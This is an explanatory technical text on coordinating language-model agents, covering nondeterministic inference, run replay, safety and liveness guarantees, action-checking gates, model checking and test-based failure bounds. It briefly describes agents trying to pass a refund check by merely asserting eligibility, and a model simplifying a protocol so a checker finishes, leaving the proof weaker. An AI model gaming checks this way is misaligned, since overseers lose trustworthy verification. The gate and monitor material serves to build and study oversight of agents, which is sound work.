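### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

Even when agents take their steps in a fixed order, what their models write can still vary between runs, including at a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces most of this variation to changes in server load.

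A server processes several users' requests together in batches of varying size. To stay fast, it may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order can affect the total. In an extreme case, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

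Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Someone who tried the prompt 20 times would have only a 15 percent chance of seeing the rarer version.

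Agents can affect one another without sharing a file or sending a message. If two agents use the same model server, the timing of one agent's request can change the size of the batch that contains the other's, which can change the other agent's output.

The remedy is to make the server add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the time to complete 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some improvements. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of 61.5 percent, which matches the increase from 26 to 42 seconds, and says the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, later reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent.

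According to *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needs reproducible output can force its whole batch onto the slower method and cut throughput by 56 percent. *LLM-42* proposes generating text at full speed, then checking it and redoing any part that fails. The extra computation then depends mainly on how many requests need reproducible output. *CoRun* (2026) instead relies on padding and scheduling, because most ordinary operations give a token the same result at any position in a batch of a given shape.

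Factors other than batch size can also change the result. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if the same prompt and starting state for the random draws always give exactly the same scores, however the server schedules the work. The definition also covers random sampling, because the same scores and draws produce the same tokens.

Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program for running models. They varied the batch, how the server split up a long prompt, and whether it reused earlier work. Three of the four deterministic set-ups matched in every comparison with a Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every type of test with a Gemma model. When only the batch varied, the Gemma scores matched in 65 to 86 percent of comparisons, up from 24 to 27 percent in the ordinary modes. A mismatch doesn't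 always change the text, since the same token may still get the highest score.

Reusing earlier work matters especially for agents, because every step adds to a long context that the server has already processed. If the server runs short of memory and has to process the context again, the agent's next output may change. Qin and colleagues built a system called Vosti, whose results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also used proof-checking software to verify its scheduling and calculations, though the proof relies on some unverified components. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic modes but more slowly than SGLang's or either program's ordinary mode.

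### Replaying a run and predicting a new one

An operator can replay an earlier run without deterministic inference if the record contains every model output, every tool result, and the order in which the steps took effect. Software replays these without calling the model, so the server's load doesn't affect the result. A replay can show when the canary received the wrong image, or whether a new version of the locking software would have handled the same requests correctly.

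A replay works only while every agent sees what it saw in the original run. If the operator changes the balance that A reads, A's recorded reply no longer applies, and the model has to generate a new one. With deterministic inference, the random draws stay the same, so any difference in the reply must come from the changed balance.

Deterministic inference reproduces an earlier run only if every input is the same. A new date in the prompt or a slower reply from a tool can change an agent's context and therefore what it does next. Runs on different days rarely have identical inputs, even if the users' requests haven't changed.

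Suppose the ten-unit server always handles requests in the order A, B, C, but A's model outputs a request for 5 units instead of 6 in one run out of ten. The server then serves A and C in 90 percent of new runs, and A and B in the rest. If the operator recorded a run in which A requested 6, every replay of it will end with A and C served. The operator would need 22 new runs for a 90 percent chance of seeing C go unserved at least once.

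## Guarantees that hold on every branch

An operator who can't predict the order of arrival on the ten-unit server can still guarantee that the server will stay within its cap and that C's job will run, but not that A's will.

### Safety, liveness and waiting time

Computer scientists divide such guarantees into safety and liveness properties. A safety property rules out something bad, such as handing out an eleventh unit. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as B's job running. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both in terms of unfinished runs. A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterward can repair it. A liveness property has no such point, because every unfinished run could still go on to satisfy it.

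Freedom from deadlock and first-come, first-served service are safety properties, while freedom from starvation is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of a single run combines a safety part with a liveness part. For example, "A finishes, and B does not start before then" combines the safety property that B never starts before A finishes with the liveness property that A eventually finishes.

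The difference matters when a user complains. A log that shows eleven units in use proves that the operator broke the cap. But a log that shows B losing a thousand evenings in a row doesn't disprove a promise that B's job will run eventually, because it could still run tomorrow. B's user should ask for a limit on the wait. Schneider (2000) points out in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a maximum waiting time is a safety property, whereas a promise that nobody waits forever is not. If A and B take turns, each has a maximum waiting time.

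### A gate in front of the server

A gate is a program that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that would break a rule. To enforce the cap, the gate counts the units in use, g, and allows a request for r units only if g + r ≤ 10. The count starts at zero, every allowed request leaves it at 10 or below, and returning units only lowers it. The cap is therefore an invariant, whatever the models request and in whatever order.

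This proof requires the gate to check and record each request in one indivisible step. Otherwise two requests could both pass against the same balance. The agents must also have no route to the server except through the gate.

Schneider proves that a monitor that sees only the steps taken so far can enforce only safety properties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this analysis to gates for language-model agents, whose actions are often irreversible, using the example of an assistant that sends emails and payments.

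| Rule | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Payments to one recipient never exceed a daily cap | Yes, by keeping a total for each recipient and day |
| The assistant sends nothing after the user revokes access | Yes, by recording the revocation |
| No personal data goes to an unapproved recipient | Only as reliably as software can recognise personal data |
| A confirmation eventually follows every payment | No |

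Under the last rule, neither allowing nor blocking a payment works well. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come. If the gate blocks it, runs in which the confirmation would have followed are also stopped. Software could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but only if the agent can send the confirmation before the payment goes through.

A simple check can't judge an agent's intent or the meaning that the rule about personal data depends on, but a gate can avoid relying on the agent's own account. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks that use only tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't get a refund through such a gate merely by writing that the user qualifies. These checks take microseconds. When the researchers rebuilt an alternative in which a language model reads the whole dialogue before each change, simulations took 74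 percent longer. Other gates enforce the order of actions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes rules such as "this call must come before that one", which software checks while the model is still writing the call.

A gate that refuses every action never breaks a safety rule, but no gate can ensure progress. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), gates intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94 percent of episodes, but agents often ran out of turns before finding a permitted alternative. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), by contrast, small checks on tool calls and database contents raised task success because they stopped actions that would have silently corrupted the data beyond recovery. An operator may not be able to tell from earlier logs which effect a gate will have. Ray shows that runs recorded without a gate may not predict runs with one, because a refusal changes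 what the agent tries next.

### Checking every path

Model checking automatically checks whether a guarantee holds on every branch. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) describes a checker that takes a finite model of a system and a formula in branching-time logic. Each formula starts with A ("on every path") or E ("on some path"), followed by G ("always") or F ("eventually").

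In the compute example, let u be the number of units in use, and let a, b and c mean that agents A, B and C have their units.

| Formula | Meaning | True at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| AG(u ≤ 10) | On every path, the server always stays within the cap | Yes |
| AF c | On every path, C eventually gets its units | Yes |
| AF a | On every path, A eventually gets its units | No |
| EF a | On some path, A eventually gets its units | Yes |
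| AF(a or b) | On every path, A or B eventually gets its units | Yes |
| AG EF a | A always still has a chance of getting its units | No |

To test AF a, the checker marks every node of the tree where A has its units. It then marks any node whose immediate successors are all marked, and repeats this until nothing changes. It marks 7 of the 16 nodes but not the start, because none of the nodes that follow B's arrival is marked. The path where B arrives first is therefore a counterexample.

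For EF a, one marked successor is enough to mark a node, so 9 nodes are marked. The two extra nodes are the start and the node where only C has arrived. For AF c, all 16 nodes are marked.

The "eventually" guarantee depends on every agent sending its request. If C's agent could crash before asking, AF c would be false. Clarke and colleagues handle such cases by having the checker consider only fair paths, such as those on which every program keeps getting a chance to act. The promise to C's user then holds, provided C's agent asks.

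### Too many states

The checker's running time grows in proportion to the length of the formula and the size of the model. The compute example has only 16 nodes, which shrink to ten states if the checker merges nodes where the same agents hold units and the same agents have yet to ask. But each added agent multiplies the number of combinations. With seven agents that can each be at any of ten points in their work, there are up to ten million combinations.

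Exhaustive checking is impossible when agents reply in free text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different replies of just 20 tokens. Khan made the problem manageable by assuming that a model always gives the same output for the same input. A checker can avoid that assumption by replacing free text with a short list of choices and exploring all of them.

Suppose each agent on the server can ask for any whole number of units from 1 to 10. The six orders and 1,000 combinations of requests give 6,000 branches. The cap holds on all of them because it depends only on the gate. The promise to C fails on some branches, such as those where A and B each ask for 5 units before C asks. The operator can restore the promise by having the gate reserve 4 units for C, so that C can get up to 4 units whatever A and B do. But if A needs only 5 units, A and B can no longer run together,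 so the server runs A and C for a total value of 15 instead of 17.

A guarantee can also include a probability. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes a logic with formulas such as P≥0.9[F c], which means that C has at least a 90 percent chance of getting its units. If C loses its place in one run out of ten because A's model asks for 5 units instead of 6, this formula is true, but the same formula with 0.95 is false. The operator has to measure this failure rate first, and a new prompt or model may change it.

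### Verified protocols, unverified agents

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied model checking to language-model agents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote coordination protocols for 48 tasks, and a model checker called TLC checked them for faults. Whenever TLC found a fault, it returned the steps that led to it, and Claude revised the protocol. Thirty protocols passed on the first attempt, and the rest passed after one to four repairs. Every final check took less than a minute, even for the largest protocol, which had 7.7 million states.

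Nine of the tasks used only locks, and all nine protocols passed immediately because the model reliably put the locks in alphabetical order. Messages caused most of the problems. In six cases, a coordinating agent finished after receiving the expected number of messages, but a worker retried a failed step and sent an extra message that no agent would read.

TLC checked safety properties, including freedom from deadlock. It did not check that agents would eventually finish, because a valid protocol may let a reviewer keep rejecting drafts. It also explored only a bounded model, with at most three waiting messages per channel by default.

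Xia and colleagues then tested whether verified protocols help agents in practice. They ran GPT-5-mini agents 432 times under each of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompts, and a monitor that blocks undeclared locks and messages | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the prompts only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
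| A mediator that handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room, without locks | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The strict mediator prevented the most deadlocks, but it couldn't adapt when a tool failed, which left objectives unfinished in many runs. The monitor gave agents more freedom but didn't check the order of their steps, so permitted steps could still lead to deadlock.

In a separate comparison on 15 tasks, all run with the monitor, verified protocols reduced deadlock and livelock from 31.1 to 14.1 percent of runs. Some runs still got stuck because the proof covers the protocol but not whether the agents follow it. On some of the hardest tasks, the model had also simplified the protocol so that TLC could finish, so the proof covered less.

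Checking only the run in progress takes less computation than exploring every possible state. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) does this by testing each negotiation message against fixed rules. This is fast enough for live use, but it can't find a fault on a branch that the agents have not yet taken.

### Agreement with a silent agent

Some combinations of guarantees are impossible under any protocol. Suppose three agents must agree, without a coordinator, whether to shut down a server in the morning or in the evening. The lecture notes *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* list three requirements: every agent that has not failed must eventually decide, all of them must choose the same time, and some agent must have proposed that time. The first is a liveness property, and the other two are safety properties.

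Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no protocol can guarantee all three under the following premises:

- Messages always arrive eventually, but there is no limit on how long they take or how slowly an agent works.
- One agent may crash without warning.
- The agents follow deterministic programs.

Because agents can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one, the result must depend on timing or a crash for at least one set of proposals. If all three agents propose morning, they must choose morning, and if all propose evening, they must choose evening. If the proposals alone determined the result, switching them from morning to evening one at a time would change the result at some point. But if the agent whose proposal changed crashes before sending anything, the other two can't tell which proposal it had and must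 decide the same way in both cases. The rest of the proof shows that, starting from a set of proposals that doesn't determine the result, the messages can always arrive in an order that keeps the decision open, so the agents may never decide even though every message arrives.

Designers usually relax the premise about timing. If every reply must arrive within a known limit, the others can treat a silent agent as crashed and continue. Language-model agents may reason for minutes, so the limit must be long to avoid excluding agents that are still working. Paxos instead preserves agreement at all times but makes progress only when messages arrive promptly enough. Designers can also drop the premise that programs are deterministic. Agents that make random choices can reach a decision with probability 1, though nobody can predict how long it will take.

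### Trade when values are private

In the compute example, A's user could pay B's user 8.5 for the five units because each knew what the other's job was worth. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied what happens when these values are private. One seller owns an object that one buyer wants. Their values are independent random draws from overlapping ranges, and each knows only its own. No trading rules can then meet all four of these conditions:

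- They trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.
- Each does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else contributes money.

Suppose the buyer pays the value the seller reports, and the seller receives the value the buyer reports. Neither can improve its own price by lying, so both can be honest. A's user then pays 8, but B's user receives 9, so the operator has to add the missing 1.

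Without a subsidy, the users could submit sealed prices and trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's price is at least the seller's. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, then in one equilibrium a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 0.83 and a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 2.5. A's user would offer 6.83 and B's user would ask for 7.83, so they would miss a worthwhile deal. Users in this equilibrium trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 2.5, and they achieve about 84 percent of the possible gain.

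Designers often drop the guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens, or let the operator pay a subsidy. A company that owns both agents can require them to trade, or inspect the jobs and set the values itself. The operator of the shared server can also avoid the problem by auctioning the units before anyone holds them, since the theorem applies to A and B only because the server gave B the units for arriving first.

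### Moving one at a time

In some systems, agents are certain to settle, although nobody can predict where. Suppose four agents have jobs of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1, and each tries to run its job on the less loaded of two servers. All four start on server 1. An agent moves only if the other server's load, with the agent's job added, would be lower than its current server's load.

| Moves so far | Loads if a large job moves first, then a small one | Loads if the two small jobs move first |
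|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| 1 | 4 and 2 | 5 and 1 |
| 2 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 |

Both sequences end in an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by moving alone. With loads of 4 and 2, moving a large job would only swap the loads. The order of moves therefore determines whether the servers share the work equally.

The agents always reach an equilibrium because each move lowers the sum of the squared loads. If an agent with a job of size w moves from a server with load L to one with load M, the sum changes by 2w(M + w − L), which is negative whenever the move helps the agent. In the table, the sum falls from 36 to 20 to 18 in one case, and from 36 to 26 to 20 in the other. There are only 16 ways to place four jobs on two servers, and no arrangement can repeat because the sum always falls, so the agents stop within 15 moves. In game theory, a potential is a number that changes in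 the same direction with every improving move, and a game that has one is a potential game.

The operator can also promise that the heavier load will never be more than a third above the best possible. If the heavier server has load H and at least two jobs, one of those jobs has size H/2 or less. That job's agent doesn't want to move, so the other server must have a load of at least H/2. The total is then at least 1.5H, so a perfectly equal split would still leave at least 0.75H on each server. If the heavier server has only one job, no arrangement could make the heavier load smaller.

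None of this holds if agents move at the same time. All four would see an empty second server and move there, then see an empty first server and move back, repeating this forever. The same can happen if they take turns but rely on old readings of the loads. The gate can prevent this by allowing one move at a time and checking the current loads before each one.

### What clean test runs prove

If an operator has no proof, repeated tests can put an upper limit on the failure rate. When each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent.

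| Clean runs, with no failures | Failure rate that the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limits, such as 15 percent for 20 runs. The 16 percent limit for Hasan and BusiReddyGari's 20 runs comes from a slightly more cautious method. Khan's software for preventing causal cascades had no failures in 120 sessions, so its failure rate could still be as high as 2.5 percent. Claiming a rate below 1 percent takes about 300 runs with no failures, or about 475 with one.

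The calculation also assumes that the operator tests one fixed system once. If an operator tries ten versions that each fail 1 percent of the time, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one completes 300 runs without a failure. The operator should therefore test the chosen version again with new runs.

A limit on the failure rate found by testing applies only to the conditions tested. If the operator always starts A's agent first on the ten-unit server, A's job will run in all 300 tests, but it will fail half the time once the requests arrive in random order. Testing random schedules helps but can miss a rare fault. Three agents with three steps each have 1,680 possible schedules. If exactly one of them causes a deadlock and all are equally likely, 300 random runs will miss it 84 percent of the time. The failure rate would be below 1 percent, but a system that runs 1,000 times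 a day would deadlock about every other day. A model checker that explores every schedule would find the fault before launch.

The limit also applies only to the models in the test. If the provider updates A's model and A starts asking for 5 units more often, 300 clean runs with the old model are weak evidence that C will still get its units.
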